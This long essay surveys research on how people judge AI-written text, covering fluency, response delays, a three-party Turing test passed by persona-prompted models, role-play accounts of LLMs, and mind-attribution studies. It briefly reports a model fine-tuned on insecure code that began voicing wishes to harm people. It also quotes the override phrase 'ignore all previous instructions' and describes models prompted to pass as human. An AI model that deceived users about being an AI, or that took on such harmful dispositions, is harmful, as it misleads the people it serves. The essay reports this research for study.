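With the stories, readers preferred the faithful version even though it was harder to read, and they thought the system behind it was more intelligent and humanlike. With Aurelius, none of the differences was statistically reliable. Nobody in the study could be expected to check the Chinese, since the team had excluded two people who reported knowing it, but the English original was on the screen throughout. A reader must understand a 72-word sentence to notice that a paraphrase has dropped part of its argument, and many readers may not have understood it.

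Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, meaning that people can have the evidence in front of them and still be unable to judge by it. They do not claim to have shown that readers judged by ease of reading instead. Readers never favored the easier version by a reliable margin, and the single question about overall quality does not distinguish readers who missed what was lost from those who noticed but thought the added clarity was worth it. Even the faithful version of Aurelius was far easier than the original, so it and the easier version may have felt much the same to read.

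The timing of the experiment is another weakness. The team assigned people at random to the stories or to Aurelius, but showed the easier versions in one period and the faithful ones in another, between August 2023 and February 2025. Opinions about AI may have changed in the meantime. A general change would probably have moved the ratings for Aurelius too, and those ratings hardly moved, but Mao and colleagues can't rule out a more complicated change.

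The links between the ratings are only correlations. People who rated the translation highly also tended to find the system intelligent (a standardised coefficient of 0.77), and people who found it intelligent tended to find it humanlike (0.65). Mao and colleagues used theory to order these judgments from quality to intelligence to humanlikeness, but participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and the influence could run the other way. The scales also overlap. One question on the intelligence scale is whether the system can give a useful and accurate translation, which is close to a question about quality. One question on the humanlikeness scale is how smart the system seems, and the others concern understanding, anticipation and planning. None is about feeling, so a high score shows that people attributed agency to the system, but not whether they also attributed experience to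 it.

The faithful stories scored higher partly because a person had revised them by hand. Readers who found them more intelligent and more humanlike were crediting the machine with some of that person's work, much as ELIZA's users credited the program with Weizenbaum's observations about people.

### Explanations and waiting

People consider how much effort an answer seems to have taken to write, as well as how much it takes to read. An explanation is one sign of effort by the writer. Mao and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can make people more confident without making them better at assessing accuracy. A long, orderly explanation gives readers more to agree with, but a wrong answer can come with one too.

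Waiting has a similar effect, even when the delay is unrelated to the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to do three short tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. About half had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others had tasks such as improving a draft email to a friend. The server held back each reply until 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the participant's message, depending on the group, and then displayed it at a fixed speed. During the wait, the screen showed a pulsing cursor and no label describing the model as thinking.

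People rated replies as more thoughtful when they waited 9 or 20 seconds for them instead of 2, although the same model wrote all the replies. On a seven-point scale, the average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. Ratings of usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, with no further gain at 20. The wait made no reliable difference to how much people trusted the information, or to whether they thought the replies showed a correct understanding of the task.

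Tan and colleagues then asked the 140 people who noticed a delay how it affected them. The largest group, 63 people, said it made little or no difference. Another 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and others suspected a bad connection. The belief that the AI was thinking could explain the higher ratings, though people may have looked for a reason for the delay only when asked.

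It is reasonable to expect a more considered answer from a colleague who takes a day over a question than from one who replies at once. A delay can also be informative with AI systems, since some offer a slower mode that reasons for longer to improve accuracy. In this experiment, a timer on the server set the delay, and users could not tell it from a delay caused by longer reasoning.

### When ease is a sound cue

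It is reasonable to use ease as a cue to truth, because it is often a good one. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that we learn to trust this cue because easy statements tend to be true. To test this, he reversed the usual relation in a learning phase, so that easy statements were false and hard ones true. Participants afterwards judged easy statements *less* likely to be true. Experience can therefore change the habit, at least within an experiment.

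The change may be narrow, however. Vogel and colleagues describe a follow-up in which participants learned to associate clear print with falsehood, then judged new and previously seen statements that varied in print clarity. They stopped trusting clear print but continued to trust repetition. By analogy, a person who has learned to distrust one sign of quality in chatbots, such as confident phrasing, may still rely on others.

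Whether a cue such as repetition is worth trusting depends on its source. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, a preprint, uses a formal model to show that believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate if the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. For example, if a friend giving directions from memory says "second left" today and again next week, her answer is less likely to be a random mistake than if she had said it only once.

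Clear prose is also evidence that a person understands the subject. Someone who tries to explain osmosis without understanding it usually gets stuck on the mechanism, and the paragraph becomes vague or contradicts itself. Learning a subject and writing about it clearly both take effort, so people who have done one have often done the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of students who understand osmosis write a clear paragraph about it, and 20% of students who don't understand it do too. A clear paragraph then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of understanding, which is fairly good evidence.

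A language model writes clearly because its developers reward clear answers on every subject, and it can write just as clearly when its facts are wrong. For example, GPT-3 described the creaminess of peanut butter and feathers as fluently as it praised peanut butter and pineapple. If a model writes clearly in 98% of its correct answers and 96% of its wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so the clarity of an answer is almost no evidence that it is correct.

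Clear explanation may well go with knowledge in people. Simple language is part of what makes a text easy to read, but it is a poor stand-in for clear explanation. Oppenheimer cites a study of class assignments in which students who used more long words also had higher SAT scores and better exam grades, so readers who mark an author down for long words may be marking down some of the more able writers. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* compares the wording of original studies with the outcomes of 299 attempts to repeat them. The studies that replicated tended to use detailed and complex language.

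The figures of 98% and 96% are also only a guess. Mao and colleagues cite model-written texts that read well but are unreliable, such as summaries of scientific papers that claim more than the papers did, and fluent answers that people find trustworthy although the evidence supplied doesn't support them. These cases show that clear prose can be inaccurate, but not how often it is. To find that out, someone would have to collect one current model's answers to many questions with known answers and compare how easily the right and wrong ones read, which none of these studies did. The wrong answers might be a little harder to read, for instance because difficult questions lead to both more errors and more tangled explanations. Ease of reading would then still be some evidence of accuracy, though probably much weaker evidence than it is in a student's essay.

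How easily text reads is more useful for comparing models than for judging a single answer. The old recurrent networks wrote incoherently, and a reader who concluded that they understood little was right. But someone using a current assistant usually needs to know whether a particular answer is correct, and nearly all of the assistant's answers read well.

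## A Turing test that language models passed

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person at the same time and has to say which is which. The judge can therefore compare the machine's answers with a person's, which someone reading a single fluent answer can't do. Alan Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought was too vague to discuss. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would do so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the person after five minutes of questions.

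For decades, no program convincingly passed the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026) report in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that three language models have now passed. Their March 2025 preprint covered the first two, and the version published in the journal PNAS in May 2026 added a third model and longer games.

### The games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator chatted with another participant and an AI system in two side-by-side windows. Each of these witnesses had to convince the interrogator that it was the human. After five minutes at most, the interrogator chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and wrote down a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games. A typical conversation had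 eight messages, so most interrogators saw only about four replies from each witness.

The test is harder for a machine when the interrogator compares it directly with a person. In a simpler version, the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human, so an interrogator who calls nearly everyone human will pass most machines. In an earlier study, interrogators judged GPT-4o human in 77% of such conversations. In the three-party version, the interrogator can call the machine human only by calling a real person a machine. Interrogators had correctly identified older language models in this version more than 90% of the time.

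The two main systems were GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta. Jones and Bergen tested each with two sets of instructions. In the basic set, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included things the human participants would know, such as recent news and what the study paid. The other set added a persona, a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this persona because its prompt did best of five in an exploratory study. GPT-4o, with the basic instructions, and ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s, served as baselines.

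These are the win rates, meaning how often interrogators chose the machine as the human:

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

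Jones and Bergen say a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance, so it needs a win rate of about 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona did much better than that in both groups. LLaMa's pass is less certain. It won 49 of its 108 games with undergraduates, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so the students may have had some ability to spot it. Turing's prediction is an easier standard to meet. Both models met it even without the persona, since interrogators then picked the right witness only 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 62% against LLaMa. ELIZA did not meet it, because interrogators spotted it 77% of the time.

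Because five minutes may be too short to question someone properly, Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each with 205 people from Prolific. A typical conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. LLaMa had won 65% of the five-minute games on Prolific, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but they still could not reliably pick the person. No model played the longer games without the persona, so we don't know whether GPT-5 needed it.

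We can also use the win rates to calculate how strongly a verdict of "human" supported the witness being human. In the ELIZA tests, interrogators judged the real person to be human 77% of the time and the program 23% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 in favour of the witness being human. For GPT-4.5 with the persona, the figures were 27% and 73%, a ratio of about 0.37. Someone who knew the GPT-4.5 figures should have taken a verdict of "human" as evidence that the witness was the machine.

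### What the interrogators relied on

Turing expected harder questions than most interrogators asked. In his paper, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a move in a chess position. In the games, interrogators made small talk about things like daily activities or jobs in 61% of their conversations, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

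The reasons interrogators gave afterwards were most often about linguistic style (27%). One wrote that "they had a typo". Another 23% of the reasons were about how the conversation went, such as whether a witness avoided questions. Many interrogators just had a feeling, and one explained a choice with "I don't know why, it feels right".

Interrogators did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a lot of writing about what being in love or feeling the wind on one's face is like, so they can easily produce more of it. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a trick like telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators, so it isn't certain that the methods themselves worked.

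Verdicts were among the most accurate when interrogators took a witness's ignorance as a sign of a person. One interrogator chose a witness because "They didn't know something that any AI should know". Turing had foreseen something like this. He wrote that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and the machine in his example pauses for about thirty seconds over an addition problem before answering 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. In 1950 the difficulty was building a machine that could hold a conversation at all, whereas now a model that answers every question correctly reveals that it is a machine.

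A high win rate is therefore a poor measure of competence. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not reliably win more often than ELIZA, a keyword-matching program, in either group. ELIZA often won for reasons other than gullibility. Some interrogators judged it human because it did not behave like the AI systems they knew, and one wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person and differs from their idea of an AI. This would also explain how a machine can be judged human more often than real people are, since the people had no script and some presumably came across as stiff or evasive.

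People who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not reliably better at picking the person in either the short games or the long ones. Their knowledge was self-reported, though, and the study did not recruit experts, pay for correct answers or tell interrogators how they were doing. Undergraduates did better than Prolific workers with almost every strategy, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life. They still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

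### The same weights with a different character

GPT-4.5 had the same weights in both conditions. The persona condition added a description of a character to the text before the conversation, and the win rate rose from 36% to 73%. The interrogators' impression of a human being therefore did not come from a fixed property of the network, and the win rate did not measure one.

Other work suggests that changing the persona can leave competence mostly intact. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters that run on the same system and differ only in their persona descriptions. Their factual answers were equally accurate, but their tone, humour and flair differed sharply. Some characters also gave less complete answers, leaving out details that others included, so a reader could mistake a terse character for a less knowledgeable one.

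One reply is that the persona only drew out an ability the model already had, just as a director can improve an actor's performance by explaining the part without making him a better actor. Jones and Bergen argue similarly that every AI system needs some instructions, that ELIZA's behaviour comes entirely from instructions people wrote, and that a language model with none would fail simply because it admits to being an AI. Developers could also train the same manner into the weights, so that the model needed no prompt. On this view, the 36% understates what GPT-4.5 could do, because its usual assistant manner hid some of its ability.

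This reply is right about the ability to play the part. No one wrote GPT-4.5's replies in advance, and a few lines of description were enough for it to keep up a shy teenager's side of a conversation on whatever the interrogator brought up. But the basic instructions had already given the model its goal, and it did not work out that slang and reserve would help. Jones and Bergen had to work that out for it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can come across as human but may be less good at working out how to do so. Judging what another person will find convincing is part of functional competence, and Jones and Bergen supplied much of it here, as Weizenbaum did for ELIZA, though later models may need less help.

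Jones and Bergen also argue that a model can't win through superficial tricks of style alone, because it has to seem more human than at least half of the people it is compared with. But if interrogators judge mostly by style, a good enough style might suffice. Two further conditions would help to settle this. In one, the human witnesses would also play an introverted nineteen-year-old, and Jones and Bergen say that people might then have done as well as the model. In the other, the model would play a very different character, such as a retired accountant who writes in full sentences. If its win rate fell back to 36%, the slang accounted for most of its success, but if the rate stayed high, any believable character might be enough.

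### The character and the network

If the impression changes with the character, perhaps it was always an impression of the character. An early version of this idea appears in *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023), which describes people who built a coding assistant from a language model and found it hard to talk to the assistant without sensing two intelligent agents in conversation. They thought the user and the model were really writing a dialogue together. The user writes one part, and the model produces plausible text for the other, based on a description of a character and what that character has said so far.

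Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the idea in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They recommend describing a chat assistant as playing a role, so that we can use words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them to the network. They use the game of twenty questions to show why the distinction matters. The person answering starts by choosing an object. A language model can say that it has thought of one, answer the questions consistently and then name an object that fits. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. So the model need not have chosen an object at the start. Shanahan and his co-authors suggest that the same is true of the character, and that at any point the model can continue as any of the many characters who fit the text so far.

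An interrogator who asked the shy teenager where they grew up would similarly have got the name of a town, because a teenager has a home town. The answer is information about the character, but it is not evidence that anything in the network specified a town before the interrogator asked.

The persona selection model, from Marks and colleagues, adds an account of how training produces the characters. They compare the network to an author. In their example, a pre-trained Claude model continues a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the continuation, David faces a dilemma and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, the network has to represent what Linda and David each know and want. They say it makes sense to talk about David's motives, but it is risky to attribute motives to the network. The assistant is a character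 in the same sense, and training has made it the default one.

Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it surprisingly began to express wishes to harm people in unrelated conversations. On this theory, the training made the assistant more like someone who slips security holes into other people's code, and such a person is likely to be malicious in other ways too. The theory also explains why the effect went away when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing it then implied only that the assistant followed instructions.

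*Story Imprinting* (2026) is closer to the Turing test result because it compares what one model does under different personas. The models had learned from stories in which one character was more helpful than another and each had a distinctive habit. In some versions, a character started speaking like a pirate or in Shakespearean English after someone was rude to them. The default assistant picked up the helpful character's habit more strongly, but a model instructed to be sarcastic, for example, could pick up the sarcastic character's habit. The instructions therefore affected which character the model resembled, as well as its tone.

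There is also some evidence from inside the networks. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could detect emotion in a text from a model's internal activity equally well whether the model had only been pre-trained or had also received assistant training. The paper presents this as support for the persona selection model, because it suggests that networks learn about characters' emotions from human writing rather than from assistant training. A network that predicts stories well would need to track what the characters feel. That is different from feeling it, just as a novelist can write about a character's grief without grieving.

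Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. The network could be an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own purposes, or something like an operating system that runs the character and has no purposes, or something in between. Most evidence so far doesn't distinguish between the two extremes, but some shows that the character can affect text outside its own lines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a *user's* message about a coin toss that would decide which of two tasks Claude got. Heads meant a probability problem of the kind Claude tends to choose, and tails meant a harmful task of the kind it avoids. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, a preference that simulating plausible text would not explain. Over many variants, the pre-trained network behind it gave each side about half the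 probability.

If the role-play view is even roughly right, the interrogators correctly read the character as a shy young person, as it was written to be, but wrongly inferred that such a person was typing. A convincing character is evidence of skill in whatever wrote it, but doesn't show that the writer resembles the character, since a good novelist can write a convincing murderer without having killed anyone.

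### Turing's case for judging by behaviour

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson wanted more than convincing behaviour. He said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, we follow what he called a "polite convention" that everyone thinks, based on how they behave. If we cannot tell a machine from a person by talking to them, it is unfair to credit only the person with intelligence.

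Turing also accepted that a machine might think in a way very different from ours and do badly at the game, so a failure would show little. He imagined a demanding oral examination in which a machine that has written a sonnet must defend its choice of words. When asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", it answers that the line wouldn't scan. Four replies about someone's weekend are much weaker evidence than that, so a reader can accept Turing's argument and still think that these games show little about thought.

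The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of good conversation is enough to make a machine intelligent. He imagined a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing. To keep the answers consistent, they might write the machine's part as Block's Aunt Bertha would have answered. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

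Many people have replied that no such table could exist. In the longer games, an interrogator typically sent each witness about 11 messages of up to 300 characters. Even if there were only a million sensible things to type at each turn, which is a large underestimate, the table would need a million replies to opening messages, 10¹² replies to pairs of messages, and 10⁶⁶ replies to sequences of 11. The Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ weights, far too few to store even a table for four messages.

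Block could accept all this, since he was asking what intelligence is, and for that question a machine only has to be conceivable. But someone asking what a real conversation is evidence of can ignore machines that nobody could build. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this point to defend Turing in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He argued that if a machine of limited size can keep answering sensibly, it can't be reading its answers from a list, so it must have some general capacity to produce them.

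How general the capacity has to be depends on what the interrogators ask. ELIZA, which isn't a table of conversations either, can reply to endless different sentences with about 50 keywords, and it won almost a quarter of its short games. The size argument rules out the most extreme way of passing without thinking, but leaves many others that need fewer resources. Harder and more varied questions would rule out more of them, but 88% of the games included no questions of knowledge or reasoning.

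### Signs that a system has learned to copy

Block's machine would seem to think because its programmers copied a person's answers into it. Language models don't store answers like that, but their training shapes them to write as people do. *What has feelings?* (2023), by Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, who work on animal minds, discusses how this affects the evidence for feeling. Researchers who study pain in animals look for behaviour that pain would explain, such as an injured animal's willingness to give something up for pain relief. An octopus that does this has not read about pain or learned which behaviour persuades people. A language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing about pain, and can produce the words that persuade us whether or not it feels anything. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. Looking for more signs won't solve it if the training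 text describes those signs too.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument, about the robot designed to greet people as a human would, also applies to the Turing test, and the persona is an unusually clear case. Pre-training had already fitted the models to human writing, and Jones and Bergen then chose, from several prompts, the one that best convinced people. When a witness selected this way writes that it is tired after class, the training and the choice of prompt fully explain the sentence, so we don't need to suppose that anyone is tired.

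Children also learn to talk about pain by copying adults, and we don't discount what they say, but their words are only part of the evidence. They cry and pull away from hot things before they can talk, and they have the same kind of nervous system as the adults they copy. For a language model that has only ever produced text, nearly all the behaviour we can observe is words.

The argument is much weaker against competence than against experience. Someone can write "I am tired" without being tired, but to imitate a person correctly adding two new five-digit numbers, a machine has to get the sum right, which means it has added them by some method. Copying can still produce a false appearance of competence if the answers were in the training text or if nobody checks them. Asking new questions and checking the answers avoids both problems. This doesn't work for experience, because we have no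 independent way to check the answers.

The argument also doesn't show that a mimic lacks the property it seems to have. Biologists long thought that the viceroy, an orange and black North American butterfly, tasted fine to birds, which avoided it because it looked like the foul-tasting monarch. In 1991 David Ritland and Lincoln Brower removed the wings from both species and fed the bodies to birds, which found the viceroy about as unpleasant as the monarch. Looking at the wings could not have settled the question, because they would have looked the same whether or not the viceroy tasted bad.

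## What changes when people are told how the text was made

Weizenbaum expected people to stop finding ELIZA intelligent once they had seen its rules. He never tested this, and ELIZA was an easy case, because a reader can follow every step from the user's sentence to the reply. Nobody can do that with a language model, and in a few minutes people can learn little more than that a network predicts the next word. Researchers have since tested how this explanation affects people's beliefs about language models, and how readers' opinion of a text changes when they learn that a machine wrote it.

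### What people believed already

Most people do not start out strongly believing that a machine has a mind. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 US adults in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). About 57% chose a number above 1. When Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 US residents the same question thirteen months earlier, 67% attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, and frequent users tended to attribute more.

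These percentages are easy to misread because they count someone who answers 2 out of 100 as attributing some consciousness. Half of the 2024 sample answered 6 or less. The same people rated ChatGPT on 20 capacities. Their ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for the ten related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and 12 for the ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

The two kinds of attribution were linked to different behaviour. Participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population, then saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The answers actually came from earlier participants and were right 62% of the time, no better than people did alone. When the advice differed from their answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those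 who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less often. People who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not follow its advice more often.

All these links are correlations. People may take ChatGPT's advice because they think it intelligent, or generally trusting people may do both. Likewise, frequent use may make a model seem more conscious, or people who are impressed by it may use it more. Jacobs and colleagues studied exposure directly and, according to Colombatto and colleagues, found that as few as three answers from a language model led people to attribute more mental capacities to it.

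The content of the answers seems to matter too. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes an earlier survey in which 123 South Korean adults rated how conscious 99 passages of AI-written text seemed. The researchers coded each passage for eight features, including knowledge, fluency, logical reasoning and empathy. Passages in which the model reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion seemed more conscious, and apparent knowledge mattered less. LaMDA's talk of emotions and self-awareness, which persuaded Blake Lemoine, had both features.

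The same feature could go with higher ratings from one person and lower ratings from another, and for 41 of the 123 people, the eight features did not reliably predict the ratings. The survey also did not compare versions of the same passage with and without a feature, so it does not show that adding a sentence of self-reflection to an answer would make it seem more conscious. If adding one did have that effect, developers could raise or lower the impression through training. Kang and Kim point out that models often give standard denials when asked whether they are conscious, and that these denials may reflect training policy rather than any stable self-assessment.

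### Three videos about the same technology

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of explanations in a preregistered experiment, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 US adults with no programming experience and little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos each lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, similar graphics and a similar passage about learning from data.

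In the "machine" video, the narrator explained next-word prediction. The "tool" video covered uses such as summarising text and gave tips for writing good instructions. In the "companion" video, the narrator said that talking to a language model is like talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you". Everyone then rated how capable current models were of 40 things, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly capable).

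Only the companion video reliably changed these ratings:

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups together |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Overall humanlikeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The names of the categories are informal. The "emotional" group, for example, includes having thoughts and holding beliefs.

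People who watched no video rated the 40 capacities 2.44 on average. The published averages imply about 2.38 for the machine and tool groups combined, so the explanations lowered the ratings by very little, if at all. Ratings for feelings were already too close to the bottom of the scale to fall much further, but the cognitive ratings were above the middle and could have fallen a lot.

The script may be part of the reason. To explain attention, a mechanism in language models, the narrator asked viewers to complete the sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". He pointed out clues they might have used, such as "summer", and said that attention works similarly. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the machine does something like what they had just done. A video about the differences between people and language models might have lowered the ratings more.

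But viewers could also have fully understood the machine video and still had no reason to lower their ratings. A short account of next-word prediction, unlike ELIZA's rules, doesn't explain how the system produces its output, so it gives someone who already thought that models could reason no evidence against that view.

The effect of the companion video is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues assigned the videos at random, so the video must have caused the higher ratings, but some viewers may simply have taken the narrator's word for it. He called language models "social and intelligent beings", and the instructions told participants to base their ratings partly on what they had just learned. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers did generalise beyond the script. The experiment does not show how long the effect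 lasted, since participants gave their ratings straight after watching.

The machine and tool videos did change other attitudes. People who watched either video felt more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted, averaging 5.15 after the machine video and 5.39 after the tool video, against 4.70 with no video. Those who watched the machine video also felt more positive about language models in general (4.98 against 4.48).

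People who watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings of the models' capacities (4.95 against 4.47), although two of the three videos hardly changed the capacity ratings themselves.

### Whether people used the answers

In August 2025, nine months after the first experiment, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new participants. This time they also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious language model whose responses GPT-4o had written in advance. Half of the responses gave the right answer and half the wrong one, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. One response first said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and later said that diving there was completely banned.

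The companion video again raised people's ratings of what language models can do, but none of the videos reliably changed how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in all four groups. Contradictions had a much larger effect. People agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the inconsistent ones. The drop was larger for people who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%.

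Learning about next-word prediction may therefore have made people quicker to distrust self-contradictory responses, even though it did not change what they thought a model could do. This is better than making them suspicious of responses in general, because a contradiction is a real fault. But half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer, so the larger drop does not show that the video helped people answer correctly.

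Using Theta may have changed beliefs more than hearing how such models work. Some participants rated the models' capacities before answering the questions, and others afterwards. In the companion group, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 among those who had not yet used Theta and 5.41 among those who had. In the tool group, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. Chen and colleagues randomized the order, so the task could have caused the difference, but these comparisons were exploratory and the overall effect across the groups was not reliable. If the effect is real, seeing a model contradict itself lowered people's opinion of its abilities, while a description of its mechanism did not.

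### The same story with a different author

People can think less of a text when they are told that an AI wrote it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments in which 27,491 participants rated poems and stories. ChatGPT had written the texts in all but one of the experiments. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written a text, and told others that the same text was by a person, usually "a participant in a prior study". The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

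The effect is small, but it was hard to remove. Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the team had tried to find circumstances in which it would disappear. According to the paper's *Online Appendix*, the researchers varied whether a text was a poem or prose, whether the narrator spoke in the first person, and whether the characters were people, animals, aliens or robots. In one experiment, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, but the next experiment did not replicate this.

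Changing how people saw the AI did not reliably reduce the penalty either. Some participants first read an article about the impressive emotional or cognitive abilities of AI, and others read about an AI author with a name, a gender and a picture. Giving the AI these human details made the penalty larger in one experiment, but that result did not replicate in two further experiments. Readers marked down text labelled as written by a person with an AI's help about as much as text credited to the AI alone.

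To check whether the AI label merely made readers more willing to say that ChatGPT's stories were poor, the researchers used five short stories by people, all winners of a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. The label lowered the appeal of these stories by 0.39 points, so readers were marking down human work because they believed that a machine had written it. A label crediting a person working with an AI lowered their appeal by the same amount.

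It is less clear that the readers were making a mistake. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* attributes the label's effect to authenticity, because readers found the texts less authentic when they believed an AI was involved. In every experiment that measured authenticity, the label's effect was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers controlled for authenticity. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the label has an effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the impressions of authenticity. A reader who already disliked the idea of an AI author might rate a text low on both authenticity and appeal.

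If authenticity is the reason, part of the penalty may be reasonable. Someone who reads a poem about regret may value it partly because a person regretted something and wrote it down. A war diary likewise becomes less interesting when we learn that its author invented it, even though the sentences are as good as before. A lack of authenticity can justify enjoying a text less, but not finding its plot less coherent. In one experiment, the penalty was similar for readers asked to judge artistry and readers asked to judge objective quality and coherence. But both groups rated the texts on the same scale of appeal, so this doesn't show that readers found the plots less coherent.

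The ratings also show how much readers' opinions depend on who they think wrote the text. Oppenheimer's readers thought more highly of a paragraph when they knew Descartes had written it, and these readers thought less of a prize-winning story when they believed an AI had written it. A reader who admires an unsigned story and is disappointed to learn that a model wrote it could just as well think more highly of the model, having learned something surprising about what models can write.

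### When a machine passes the test

The tendency Minsky described, for people to stop calling behaviour intelligent once they understand it, is now called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with a shorter version, that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* gives chess, Go, professional exams and mathematical olympiads as examples. People had treated success at each as a sign of intelligence or advanced thought, then dismissed it with the word "mere" when machines succeeded.

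In some cases they were right to change their minds. Before computers played chess well, every strong player was a person with many other abilities, so it was natural to think that strong chess required general intelligence. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could do little else. This showed a machine could play strong chess without general intelligence, so chess became weaker evidence of general intelligence in machines, though not in people, who cannot search that way.

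Changing the standard is harder to defend when the only new fact is that a machine has met it. The Turing test only partly fits that description. Gilestro complains that after models passed it, people described it as a test of deception or fluency. But Jones and Bergen's transcripts gave an independent reason to doubt the test, since the interrogators mostly made small talk and judged by style. A critic who had asked for harder questions before the result would have a stronger case than one who thought of them afterward.

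Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London who studies insect cognition, thinks much scepticism about language models has a deeper fault, which he calls the mimicry trap. People in the trap assume from the start that some kind of being can't have a certain ability. When such a being behaves in a way that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, they call it imitation, so no behaviour could change their minds.

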